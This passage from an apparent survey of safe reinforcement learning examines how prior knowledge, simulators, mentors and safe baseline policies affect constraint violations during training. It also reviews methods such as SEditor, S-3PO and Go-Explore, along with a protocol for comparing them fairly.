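Designers can also start by removing prior knowledge of the dynamics while keeping the constraints. In *System III*, Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023) had experts write constraints as logical formulas, such as "stay at least this far from every hazard". The agent learned to predict its next state and earned a reward when the prediction satisfied the formula.

In tests that included Safety Gym tasks, this agent satisfied its constraints 95% of the time, compared with 83% for two Lagrangian methods. It earned 75% of the unconstrained algorithms' return, while the Lagrangian methods earned 61% and 15%. The comparison favors the logical method, because in at least one task its formula also described how close the agent should be to the goal. The agent still violated its constraints 5% of the time. Even a correct rule cannot prevent harm if the agent has not yet learned which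 actions break the rule, or if the agent can earn enough reward elsewhere to make up for breaking it.

### Lessons from earlier tasks

An agent that has already learned several tasks in a building may not need a written rule against driving into walls. Karimpanal and colleagues extract such rules from the value functions of earlier tasks. A value function $Q_i^*(s,a)$ estimates the return in task $i$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The method measures how bad an action is by

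$$w_i(s,a) = \left|1 - \frac{Q_i^*(s,a)}{V_i^*(s)}\right|,$$

where $V_i^*(s)$ is the value of the best action in that state. The method looks for actions for which $w_i$ is high in all the earlier tasks. Turning left may be bad for one delivery and good for another, but driving into a shelf is bad for both. From these actions, the method learns a prior, a value function that rates actions by how bad they tend to be in any task. When the agent explores a new task, the method usually rejects any action whose rating is below the average for that state, and picks another at random.

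The team also derived how errors in the prior affect safety. Let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of actions, $U$ the number that are unsafe, $\rho$ the probability of consulting the prior and $C$ its correctness, which falls when it mistakes unsafe actions for safe ones. Compared with random exploration, the probability of an unsafe action is multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(|\mathcal{A}|\,C - U)}{|\mathcal{A}| - U}.$$

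With four actions, one of them unsafe, and $\rho = 0.95$, a perfect prior removes 95% of unsafe exploratory actions. A prior with $C = 0.8$ removes about 70%, and one with $C = 0.25$ has no effect. At $C = 0$, the agent takes 32% more unsafe actions than it would by choosing at random.

In a grid of rooms, a prior from four earlier tasks reduced collisions while the agent learned a fifth. The method also reduced unsafe events in two other environments. In one of them, a Lagrangian method that received the true constraint was much safer than the method using the prior, although it learned the task poorly. An agent that learns the earlier tasks by ordinary trial and error also has collisions while learning them. The net benefit is therefore largest when the agent learns those tasks in a simulator, or when many later tasks can use the same prior.

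Karimpanal and colleagues then changed the map. After they added or removed some obstacles, the old prior was still a useful starting point for learning a new one. When they moved most obstacles two cells up and two to the right, the layout looked much the same, but starting from the old prior was slightly worse than starting from nothing because it marked the wrong places as unsafe.

The formula covers unsafe actions that the prior allows, but not safe actions that it forbids. Karimpanal and colleagues expected the second kind of error only to slow learning, but Doan, Le and Ta (2025) found a worse effect in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*. Their agent had to cross a grid with strips of lava and earned a reward only at the far corner. With the prior, it stayed near the start and earned nothing on any of the three maps, although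 two were of types used to train the prior.

The rule for rejecting actions explains this result. Unless all actions in a state have equal ratings, at least one is below average, so the method treats it as unsafe even when there is no lava nearby. In the earlier grid of rooms, each wasted step slightly reduced the agent's reward, which gave it information about its progress. On the lava maps, an agent that never reached the goal received no such information.

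Doan and colleagues added a neural network that learns to recognise states from which one step could lead into lava. The agent consults the prior only in states that resemble them. This agent could reach the goal, and it outperformed all the others on two of the three maps. It entered the lava more often than the agent that stayed near the start, but much less often than agents with no safety method. Each result averages only three runs, and scores on two maps varied widely between runs, so the ranking is less certain than the explanation for the failure.

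### Starting with a safe policy or safe records

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) set the stricter requirement that the agent should not enter any unsafe state during training. Their method needs a starting policy that stays within a safe set of states. This policy need not be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough to explore the safe set. Engineers can base it on an existing controller or fit it to records that contain no unsafe states.

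The agent learns a value function $Q$ from the starting policy's experience, and only then produces a new policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\pi_b$ is the starting policy with a small probability added for every action, and $\lambda$ controls how closely the new policy follows $\tilde\pi_b$. Suppose the starting policy takes the perimeter 90% of the time and the short cut 10%, and $Q$ is 3 points higher for the short cut. With $\lambda = 1$, the new policy takes the short cut 69% of the time. If the starting policy had taken the short cut only once in 1,000 trips, the new policy would take it on about 2% of trips.

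The same knowledge can both protect an agent and limit its performance. The method provides no way to determine whether the starting policy avoids the short cut because it is dangerous or because nobody thought of using it.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with holes in the ice and on a pole balanced on a cart. On the grid, the agent outperformed its starting policy. On most versions of the cart task, it also learned more reliably than existing methods that used the same starting policy. In the two most restricted versions, imperfect estimates of the starting policy made the agent overly cautious, and it performed poorly.

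Strict safety here depends on assuming that the starting policy stays in the safe set, which the proofs do not show. A policy fitted to safe records can still occasionally choose an unsafe action, so the team trains from the records alone in that case. An agent that has never seen harm also has no direct evidence of what to avoid. On the grid, untried actions kept a value of zero, which made them less attractive than safe routes to the goal, which had positive values. In a task where the agent loses points at every step, zero could be the highest value available. Only the pull towards the starting policy would then discourage the agent from trying something dangerous.

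The amount of data needed depends on how rare the important situations are. If the loading dock is wet on 1 trip in 100, then 100 randomly chosen trips have a 63% chance of including at least one wet trip, and 300 have a 95% chance. One example is rarely enough to learn from, so engineers may need to record wet trips deliberately.

Adding more records of the same kind helps little. The records need enough variety to show how to recover from an awkward position and enough successful deliveries to show how to finish the task. People can provide them by driving the robot, which is slow and expensive. A hand-written controller is cheaper to run, but it may repeat the same few routes. An agent exploring a simulator can add variety, although its records also contain the simulator's errors.

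### Finding wrong assumptions

Overly strict assumptions are harder to detect than overly permissive ones. If engineers overestimate how well the robot brakes, a near miss may reveal the mistake, but if they wrongly forbid an aisle, the robot never enters it and collects no evidence that it is safe. More experience under the same rule does not correct this error, and the violation count stays at zero.

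A record without violations does not by itself show that the prior knowledge is good. Designers should also measure how often the agent finishes its task, how much of the environment it visits and how often each rule changes its action. If a rule changes many actions in places with no known hazard, they can relax it in the evaluation environment and see whether reward rises without more violations. This test would wrongly favour removing a rule that guards against a danger the simulator does not represent, such as a weak floor, so designers need to know why each rule exists before they relax it.

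One way to test for permissive errors is to change one assumption at a time, as the air hockey team did with the arm's speed. The test also shows which direction is safer. Setting the arm's speed limit too low mainly reduced the number of goals, while setting it too high led to more violations. For smoothness constants, a high value is safer because a low one makes the environment look more predictable than it is. But a high value can also rule out every policy. With the constant of 100 in the earlier SPiDR example, no policy would meet the budget, not even one that keeps the robot parked.

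## What can be learned safely with no prior knowledge

An agent with no prior domain knowledge starts with no wrong assumptions, but it cannot recognise a dangerous action before trying it. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can survive its first mistakes.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. In world A, the left door kills it and the right door gives it 1 point a day forever. In world B, the doors are swapped. The agent can't observe any difference between the two worlds before it chooses.

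Let $q$ be the probability that the agent opens the left door. The agent has the same information in both worlds, so $q$ is the same in both. It dies with probability $q$ in world A and $1-q$ in world B, so its average probability of death is one half for any $q$. If it can also refuse to choose, and does so with probability $r$, the average falls to $(1-r)/2$. Only an agent that always refuses is certain to survive in both worlds, but it never earns anything.

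A better algorithm or more computing time would not help, because the agent can't observe which door is fatal until it has opened one. Prior knowledge would help. For example, if the agent has a floor plan that marks the fatal door correctly nine times in ten, following the plan cuts its risk of death to 10%.

Leike (2016) gives an earlier version of this argument in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* and credits it to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. In the first environment, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other leads to a reward of 0. A second environment swaps these rewards. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Whichever action the agent takes, its regret after $m$ steps is $m$ in one of the two environments, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per step will shrink.

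*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It sorts the assumptions researchers use to get around the problem into three groups: every mistake is recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or somebody helps the agent. Help is also a source of knowledge, but the agent receives it later.

The problem is very different when the agent can recover from its mistakes. If opening the wrong door loses the agent 10 points instead of killing it, the agent opens that door at most once, and its total loss averages 5 points however many days follow.

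### The price of refusing

Refusing a possibly dangerous action can lose a lot of reward if the danger turns out not to exist. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) considers a learner that must stay safe and starts with a set of actions it knows are safe. If nothing it observes within that set can show that another action is safe, it loses at least a fixed amount in every round. In the warehouse, the perimeter earned 7 points per trip and the short cut 10. If the short cut is safe but the robot can never establish this, it forgoes 3,000 points over 1,000 trips.

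An agent can do better if it knows how quickly danger can increase. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that already has a policy for its task. In each round, the agent observes a situation and either follows the policy or abstains. If it abstains, it earns 0 and does not learn what the policy would have earned. Following the policy earns at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit.

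Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy earns a positive reward in a fully familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from there. If the familiar reward is 0.5 and $L = 0.1$, the policy loses nothing within 5 units and at most 0.3 at a distance of 8. The agent can therefore explore nearby situations with limited losses, as their algorithm does. The algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero when the situations come independently from a fixed distribution. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of variables describing a situation grows.

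If every situation is far from the familiar one, the agent can find out how well a policy performs only by risking a huge loss. The policy might earn 1 everywhere, or its reward might fall by $L$ with each unit of distance from the familiar situation. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shrinking average regret in this case.

### Exploring until something breaks

An agent might pick the right door by luck. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that some agents cannot rely on luck for ever. Their agents live indefinitely, with no resets, in an environment that may have any rules a computer could simulate. The main theorem has two conditions:

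- The agent is asymptotically optimal. In every such environment, its expected future reward gets closer and closer to the best it could achieve from its current position.
- The real environment has no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions leads towards near-maximal rewards for ever.

The theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with probability at least some constant $\varepsilon > 0$. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues' term for losing the ability to destroy itself.

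The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose the warehouse robot drives off the loading dock $n$ times and then never again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the next such drive, after which every reward is maximal forever. The robot's whole experience fits both environments, but to be optimal in the second, it would have to drive off the dock again. Since it must become optimal in every environment, it cannot stop after any finite number of tries.

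If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $0.99^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps, which are states with no way back. Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality is also dangerous, even though it is a weaker requirement. It compares the agent only with what is possible from its current state, so an agent in a trap meets it as long as no other policy would do better there.

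The theorem does not specify how long destruction takes. Incapacitation can also be harmless. If engineers permanently wall off the loading dock, the robot can no longer fall from it and may be just as useful as before. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it cannot destroy itself.

An agent can also avoid the result by not trying to become optimal everywhere. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while another gives nothing at first but might start to give 1 at some unknown time. After the second action fails at step 100, the agent thinks there is about a 1% chance that it will ever give a reward. The agent expects to lose more reward than it gains by trying again, so it stops exploring. But the 1% comes from the agent's initial beliefs, and Leike shows that badly chosen beliefs can prevent such an agent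 from exploring at all.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, normally acts on what it has learned but sometimes lets the mentor choose, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The mentor does not have to be an expert, but the people who employ the mentor must trust it not to cause the disaster they fear. Mentee is an idealisation because it considers every environment that a computer could simulate.

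These guarantees concern long-run performance, but *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds one about safety. Its agent takes the most probable models of the world that together cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and plans for the worst of them. If the agent is pessimistic enough and its models are suitable, it will probably never cause an unprecedented event before the mentor does. Designers do not need to list the events they fear in advance, but the exact calculation is again impractical.

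Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, even an algorithm with a mentor either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm that avoids both outcomes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to be learned in settings where mistakes are harmless.

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to an agent that must also earn reward. The agent starts with no prior knowledge, but it needs a measure of how similar two states are to recognise unfamiliar ones. Both its regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than time. At the two doors, such an agent asks once and walks through the correct one, relying on the mentor's knowledge of the doors because it has none of its own.

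### Starting from a safe baseline

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández make a practical version of this argument. They claim that a learner with no prior knowledge cannot completely avoid harm in high-risk environments. They argue for this without proving it, but the two-door example proves it in the extreme case.

Their own method, PI-SRL, shows how much knowledge they considered necessary. It starts with a safe but mediocre baseline policy and a memory of cases, each a state paired with an action. A state is "known" if it is within a set distance of a stored one. The method has two stages:

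1. **Imitate the baseline.** In a known state, the agent repeats the stored action. In an unknown one, the baseline acts, and the agent stores what it did.
2. **Explore around it.** The agent adds a little random noise to its actions in known states. If it reaches an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent is back on familiar ground. The agent learns only from episodes that earned nearly as much as the best so far.

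Even the first stage, imitating the baseline, was difficult. García and Fernández recorded everything the baseline did over 100 helicopter episodes and stored 600,000 cases, but the imitation still kept crashing because small errors took the helicopter into states the baseline had never visited.

PI-SRL also assumes that nearby states need similar actions and that similar actions have similar effects. Both assumptions fail at the edge of a loading dock, where a few centimetres can make the difference between staying on and falling off.

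### The case for starting from nothing

The argument for zero-knowledge methods is strongest where mistakes are cheap. Suppose the warehouse robot is light and has soft bumpers, nobody is in the building, and each bump does 5 euros' worth of damage. If the robot bumps into things 600 times while learning, the damage costs 3,000 euros. A simulator that takes an engineer two months to build would cost more and might still have the wrong friction, while a robot that learns on the real floor has no sim-to-real gap to correct.

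It also has no mistaken rules to unlearn, unlike the agent on the lava maps whose prior kept it near its starting point.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives theoretical guarantees for two agents that learn in repeated episodes. An agent that knows a strictly safe policy, one that stays under the cost limit with room to spare, can avoid violations altogether with a probability as close to 1 as its designers choose. An agent that knows only that such a policy exists can keep its total violation below a fixed bound, however many episodes follow. In earlier results, the total could grow with the square root of the number of episodes.

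A learner that starts without a known safe policy can also learn one first. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns policies over an initial block of episodes, combines them into a mixture, and estimates the mixture's safety margin. It then uses the mixture as its known safe policy in later episodes. During the initial block, the agent has no such policy to rely on, so it can violate the safety constraints.

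### SEditor

SEditor, which Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) introduce in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, is a practical method of this kind. It starts with no model of which states are safe and learns two policies together. The first proposes an action $\hat a$ that should earn a high reward, ignoring safety. The second, the safety editor, sees the state and the proposal and produces a correction $\Delta a$. If each part of an action ranges from $-A$ to $A$, the robot performs

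$$a = \min(\max(\hat a + 2\Delta a, -A), A).$$

The robot's action is the first policy's proposal plus twice the editor's correction. Suppose 1 means full speed ahead and −1 full reverse. If the first policy proposes 0.9 and the editor's correction is −0.4, the robot moves ahead at 0.1. Doubling the correction lets the editor override any proposal completely.

The editor learns to reduce expected future violations but is penalized for lost reward. If the proposed action would earn 10 points and the corrected one 8, the penalty is 2. If the correction earns more, there is no penalty. Because the training objective includes future violations, the editor can learn to brake well before a collision becomes unavoidable. The weight on violations rises automatically when there are too many of them, as in a Lagrangian method.

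Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 Safety Gym tasks and two car-racing tasks, nine times each. The target was at most one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the rate allowed in the original Safety Gym experiments. On four tasks, SEditor ended with a success rate similar to that of SAC, a standard algorithm that has no safety constraint, and up to 200 times fewer violations. On the racing tasks, it was the only method to meet the target by the end of training.

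Doubling the size of a single policy's network did not produce the same results. Trajectories from one task suggest why. A Lagrangian agent with the larger network learned to avoid obstacles early but then stayed in a small area, while the editor steered the robot between the obstacles so it could keep exploring.

SEditor's low violation rate still adds up to many violations over training. An episode in Safety Gym lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the target of one violation per 2,000 steps allows an average of one every two full-length episodes. Even if SEditor had met this target from the first step, it would have had about 2,500 violations on each task over the 5 million steps of training. Yu and colleagues say that the method cannot completely avoid violations while it explores, and that the rate sometimes rises above the target again later in training. They recommend it for sim-to-real transfer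 or for training that is protected from damage.

Later methods try to reduce the harm during training. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early violations can make an agent too cautious to find good policies. They instead add learned safety information to the agent's description of each state, which reduced violations during training and improved performance.

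*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents RL-SGF, which can start from an unsafe policy. It recovered from one much faster than a method that adjusts a penalty. In a navigation test, violations during training stayed below 0.4% with the noisiest cost estimates and fell to zero with more precise ones. The paper counts a policy as safe if its estimated cost is within the limit, so a single trip could still be unsafe.

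### What "no knowledge" leaves in place

SEditor claims that the agent has no prior knowledge of which states are unsafe. The agent still receives a good deal of help, including some of the assumptions listed in the earlier table.

The first is a cost signal. The simulator reports every contact with an obstacle immediately and without error. In a real warehouse, somebody would have to decide what counts as harm and install sensors to detect it. The agent also receives a reward for each bit of progress towards the goal, so the designers must be able to measure its distance from the goal throughout training.

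Resets and bounded harm matter more, because they remove the two-door problem. Each step in contact with an obstacle counts as exactly 1 unit of harm, and the robot is undamaged when the next episode begins. Liaw and Plaut point out that much of the theory of learning by trial and error relies on the same conditions, often implicitly. Bounded rewards limit how much harm a single action can do, and resets release the robot from any trap at the end of the episode. A designer who applies these results to a robot among people assumes that it can make up for hitting someone by driving well afterwards.

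Better sensors also contributed. Yu and colleagues replaced the robot's simulated lidar, which measured distances in 16 directions and detected only the centres of objects, with one that has 64 directions and detects their shapes. They found that the original sensor had limited the robot, since a robot with blind spots cannot reliably avoid touching things. The designers had to know what the robot needed to detect in order to choose a better sensor.

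The remaining prior knowledge is in the algorithm's settings. The editor adds a correction to the proposed action instead of replacing it because the designers expected most proposals to be safe already. When they let the editor replace the action, the Safety Gym results were clearly worse. When they based the editor's penalty on how far it moved the action instead of on lost reward, the Safety Gym results changed little, but the agent barely improved on the racing task with obstacles.

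Designers usually find the right settings by training the agent several times. If they try ten versions and each has 2,500 violations, that makes 25,000 violations before the final run begins. Violations in a simulator do no harm, but building a simulator requires prior knowledge.

### Zero violations with a simulator

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Learn With Imagination* that their method, S-3PO, learns "with zero training violations". It works with "black-box" dynamics, so nobody has to write down the equations of motion. It might therefore look like a counterexample to the claim that safe learning requires prior knowledge.

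S-3PO relies on a safety index, a number that rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster. Before each action, a safeguard uses a model to predict the index after that action. If the proposed action is unsafe, the safeguard tests other actions in the model and picks a safe one close to the original.

Since the robot never has an accident, it gets no direct experience of what to avoid. S-3PO therefore assigns an "imaginary" cost to each proposed action, which is the difference between the index that action would have produced and the index the corrected action produces. If the proposed action would have brought the index to 0.3 and the corrected action keeps it at 0, the cost is 0.3. Training lowers the largest cost on each trajectory, so the policy gradually stops proposing unsafe actions.

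In a simulated navigation task with four hazards, the robot had no safety violations during training. When Zhao and colleagues tested the policies with the safeguard switched off, the policies' average cost was close to zero.

However, the safeguard needs a model that can predict what any action would do in the current state. The model can be a digital twin (a detailed simulator of the real system) or a neural network. Zhao and colleagues assume that it matches the environment exactly and that outcomes involve no chance. Users must specify which states are safe. The proof of zero violations also requires very short time steps, a robot that can produce any acceleration within known limits, and no more than one dangerously close obstacle at a time.

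"Black-box" therefore describes the form of the knowledge, not its amount. At the two doors, an agent using S-3PO would open each door in a perfect copy of the room, then walk through the safe one. S-3PO thus uses a separate evaluation environment at every step of training.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a simulator may be expensive, and suggest using a learned model instead and allowing for its errors. The robot would then need data from the target environment to train the model, and a safe way to start collecting it.

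## How to compare methods that start with different knowledge

S-3PO had no violations during training and SEditor could have had thousands, but only S-3PO had a perfect simulator. To judge a method, researchers have to separate its contribution from that of the knowledge they supplied.

### A protocol in six steps

1. **State what each method starts with.** List every simulator, model, dataset, safe policy, cost function and known limit. Also report how many training runs went into choosing the settings, and whether they took place in the target environment.
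2. **Count simulated and real steps separately.** Simulated steps cost computing time, while real steps can cause harm.
3. **Count violations in the target, both during learning and afterwards.** Give totals as well as rates. To measure the finished policy, switch learning off and use fresh trips.
4. **Add a baseline with the same knowledge but no selection step.** It should use the same simulator for the same number of steps, the same learning algorithm and the same fallback, if there is one.
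5. **Degrade the simulator and repeat.** For example, set the simulated floor's grip 10%, 20% and 30% too high, and leave the target unchanged. This shows how large an error the method's advantage can survive. Since the resulting policies may be dangerous, a second simulator can stand in for the target.
6. **Report uncertainty over seeds.** A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, so runs with different seeds show how much of a result is luck.

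The settings belong in the first step because they can change how methods rank. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a task in which a robot pushes a box. Lowering a setting that limits how far the policy can change in one update raised the rewards of three algorithms on this task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, moving them ahead of a fourth. A team that tunes only its own method can therefore produce a similar lead even if the idea behind the method is no better.

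### An invented example

Suppose three warehouse robots eventually deliver boxes equally fast. Robot A trains in a simulator, samples trajectories there and uses only behaviour that passes a safety check. Robot B starts with no prior knowledge and learns on the real floor. Robot C trains in the same simulator with the same algorithm as Robot A, but uses its policy on the real floor without selecting safe trajectories first.

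| Robot | Simulated steps | Real steps | Real violations | Violations per 10,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: simulator and selection | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| B: nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 | 400 | 4 |
| C: simulator only | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 3 |

Measured by total violations, nearly all the improvement comes from the simulator, which reduces the total from 400 to 3. Adding selection then reduces it to 1. Measured by rate, selection contributes more than the simulator, because the simulator lowers the rate only from 4 to 3, while selection lowers it from 3 to 1.

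C's rate is lower than B's by a factor of 1.33, but its total is lower by 133 because C drove a hundredth as far. Comparing rates leaves out C's shorter time on the real floor, which may be the simulator's main benefit. The total is the better measure for the people who work in the warehouse while the robot learns.

An average rate, such as B's 4, also doesn't show when the violations happened. If 150 of B's violations came in its first 10,000 steps, then B had 150 violations in the same number of steps in which C had 3. If B had only one violation in its last 10,000 steps, its finished policy may be as safe as A's.

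The comparison between A and C rests on just four violations. If the two robots were equally dangerous, each violation would be equally likely to belong to either, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would be

$$\frac{1 + 4 + 4 + 1}{2^4} = 62.5\%.$$

The result is therefore not evidence that selection helps. If each robot drove 50,000 steps and the counts were 5 and 15, the difference would be more informative, since two equally safe robots would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. Even A's and B's rates are hard to tell apart, because a robot that averages 4 violations per 10,000 steps would have at most one in that distance about 9% of the time. These percentages assume that violations are independent, so the evidence is even weaker if one blocked aisle caused all three of C's violations.

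### Safety Gym's measures

Safety Gym measures harm during training as a rate, not a total. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is debatable, but argue that a rate is easier to interpret and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. Multiplying the rate by the average episode length also shows whether the average training episode was within the budget. But they concede that a much longer run can "average away" early harm, as B's could. A run in which harm fluctuates can also have the same rate as a steady one.

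Their ranking rule puts every policy that exceeds the budget below every policy that meets it, regardless of reward. Between two policies that meet the budget after equal amounts of training, one dominates if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. The rule can compare A with C but not with B, because B drove 100 times as far as A.

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on 18 tasks, with three seeds each. None had a simulator or a safe policy to start with, so the differences come from the algorithms and their settings. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost. CPO, a constrained version of TRPO, recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update. All figures are relative to PPO:

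| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the budget | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO is meant to enforce the constraint throughout training, but it ended well over the budget. Both Lagrangian methods therefore beat it under the ranking rule, although they earned less than half as much reward. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because the TRPO version earned more reward but had a slightly higher cost rate.

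### Methods that share a safety model

Methods that guarantee no violations need much more knowledge. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compares three kinds. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, action projection changes it to the nearest safe one, and action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. All three need a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety. The model can be simpler than the real system, but none of these methods can be used without it.

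The team gave all three kinds of method the same set of safe states. They tested them on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, using five standard learning setups with ten seeds each. On the quadrotor, action replacement earned the most reward on average and relied least on its safety mechanism. Since the safety knowledge was the same, this difference comes from how each method uses it.

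Even so, some methods could use it better than others. The team's version of masking could only allow a box of actions with the same centre as the full range of actions. It therefore sometimes had to forbid safe actions as well as unsafe ones, which may explain part of its lower reward.

The benchmark also included the same learning algorithms without any safety model. These still had violations after their training had levelled off, while the protected versions had none. But the protected versions started with more knowledge, and a proof already guaranteed that they would have no violations if their safety model was correct. The experiment could only confirm this, because the team drew the quadrotor's disturbances from the same bounded set that the safety calculation assumed. Testing with stronger gusts than the model allows would be a natural way to apply the protocol's fifth step.

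In this task, replacement and projection earned more reward on average than the unprotected algorithms when the agent lost some reward each time the safety mechanism intervened. The comparison was unequal, but no proof guaranteed this result.

Krasowski and colleagues also explain that such benchmarks are rare because researchers have to find a safety check that every method can use efficiently, and because what counts as safe usually depends on the application.

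### What pretraining contributes

In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) ran an experiment much like the comparison between B and C. They had warehouse robots in mind but used simulated robots that navigated a cluttered hallway by camera. The robots earned reward for moving forward and incurred a cost for touching obstacles.

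The obstacles were walls in the low-stakes hallway and poles or moving human figures in the high-stakes target hallways. One group of agents learned in a target hallway from scratch, and the other trained in the low-stakes hallway first. With a four-legged robot, the pretrained agents had a much lower total cost in the target hallways and earned similar reward.

The team also measured the pretrained agents before they had learned anything in the target. The table compares them with agents trained there from scratch:

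| Robot and obstacles | From scratch: return | From scratch: cost | Pretrained only: return | Pretrained only: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, poles | 1,090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1,000 |
| Simple robot, humans | 1,040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
| Four-legged robot, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
| Four-legged robot, humans | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

Three of the four pretrained agents had low costs immediately. The fourth averaged a cost of 1,000 in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, so it was touching a pole almost constantly. It had never encountered a round obstacle and may have got stuck between two of them. Knight and Achiam attribute the benefit of pretraining mostly to the similarity between the environments. The value of a simulator therefore depends on the target environment, and the result of one comparison between B and C may not hold for other warehouses.

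### Go-Explore with and without domain knowledge

Another way to measure the value of a piece of knowledge is to run the same algorithm with and without it, as Koppejan and Whiteson did with seeded evolution. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, did this for two Atari games in which rewards are very rare, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Their algorithm samples trajectories in a game emulator, which serves as the simulator:

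1. Group similar game states into "cells", and keep an archive of the best trajectory to each cell.
2. Pick a cell and restore the emulator to the saved state.
3. Take random actions for up to 100 frames, and add any new cells or better trajectories to the archive.
4. After many repetitions, select the highest-scoring trajectories and train a neural network to do at least as well when the game includes some randomness.

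Without domain knowledge, a cell was a shrunken grey image of the screen. With domain knowledge, a cell recorded the character's position and room and, for Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys the character held.

| Game | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, average score | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| Pitfall, average score | No reward found | 59,494 |

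In Montezuma's Revenge, the extra knowledge raised the score by a factor of 15. It also reduced the number of frames needed to finish the first level from 640 million to 58 million, even though the 640 million figure leaves out the runs that never finished it. In Pitfall, many important states look almost identical on screen, so the version without domain knowledge could not tell them apart.

In Go-Explore, "without domain knowledge" refers only to the cells. Both versions, with and without domain knowledge, used a deterministic emulator that they could restore to any saved state. Restoring states cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten. Most of the rival algorithms had to handle randomness throughout training, while Go-Explore was exposed to it only in the last stage. Its score of 43,763 was almost four times the previous best, but Go-Explore had an advantage in starting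 knowledge in that comparison. Comparing its two versions with each other avoids this problem because both used the same kind of emulator.

An emulator without randomness can also lead the algorithm to select an unreliable trajectory. In an example from Ecoffet and colleagues, an agent has to cross a busy highway and could take a bridge. In the emulator, it will eventually find a sequence of steps that gets it across the road between the cars. The algorithm selects this route because it is shorter than the bridge, although no policy could repeat it reliably in real traffic. A fair test therefore has to score the final policy with randomness switched on, as the team did.

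### Whether recent papers equalise knowledge

Several recent papers give competing methods the same prior knowledge. Wendl and colleagues did this when they compared SOOPER with other methods, two of which they chose because practitioners would usually use them to improve a pretrained policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) started SOOPER and another competing method from the same offline run as its own method. These comparisons show which method makes better use of the same prior knowledge.

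Some baselines cannot use the prior knowledge that a new method starts with. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns from an initial set of recorded steps, but two of its three baselines cannot learn from records. The paper therefore let those two take the same number of steps in the target environment before it began counting violations. This equalizes the amount of experience but not its content, and it leaves out any violations during the baselines' initial steps. A user who already has records from normal operation would have to count those violations, because only the baselines would cause new ones while gaining their initial experience.

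*CAPSULE* (2026) calls its comparison with standard constrained algorithms fair because it set their cost limits to zero. This gives those algorithms a strict safety target, but it does not make up for the million recorded transitions that CAPSULE uses to train its model before the agent starts learning online. The paper leaves out methods that need known dynamics, a backup policy or human help, partly because of those requirements, although its own dataset is also prior knowledge.

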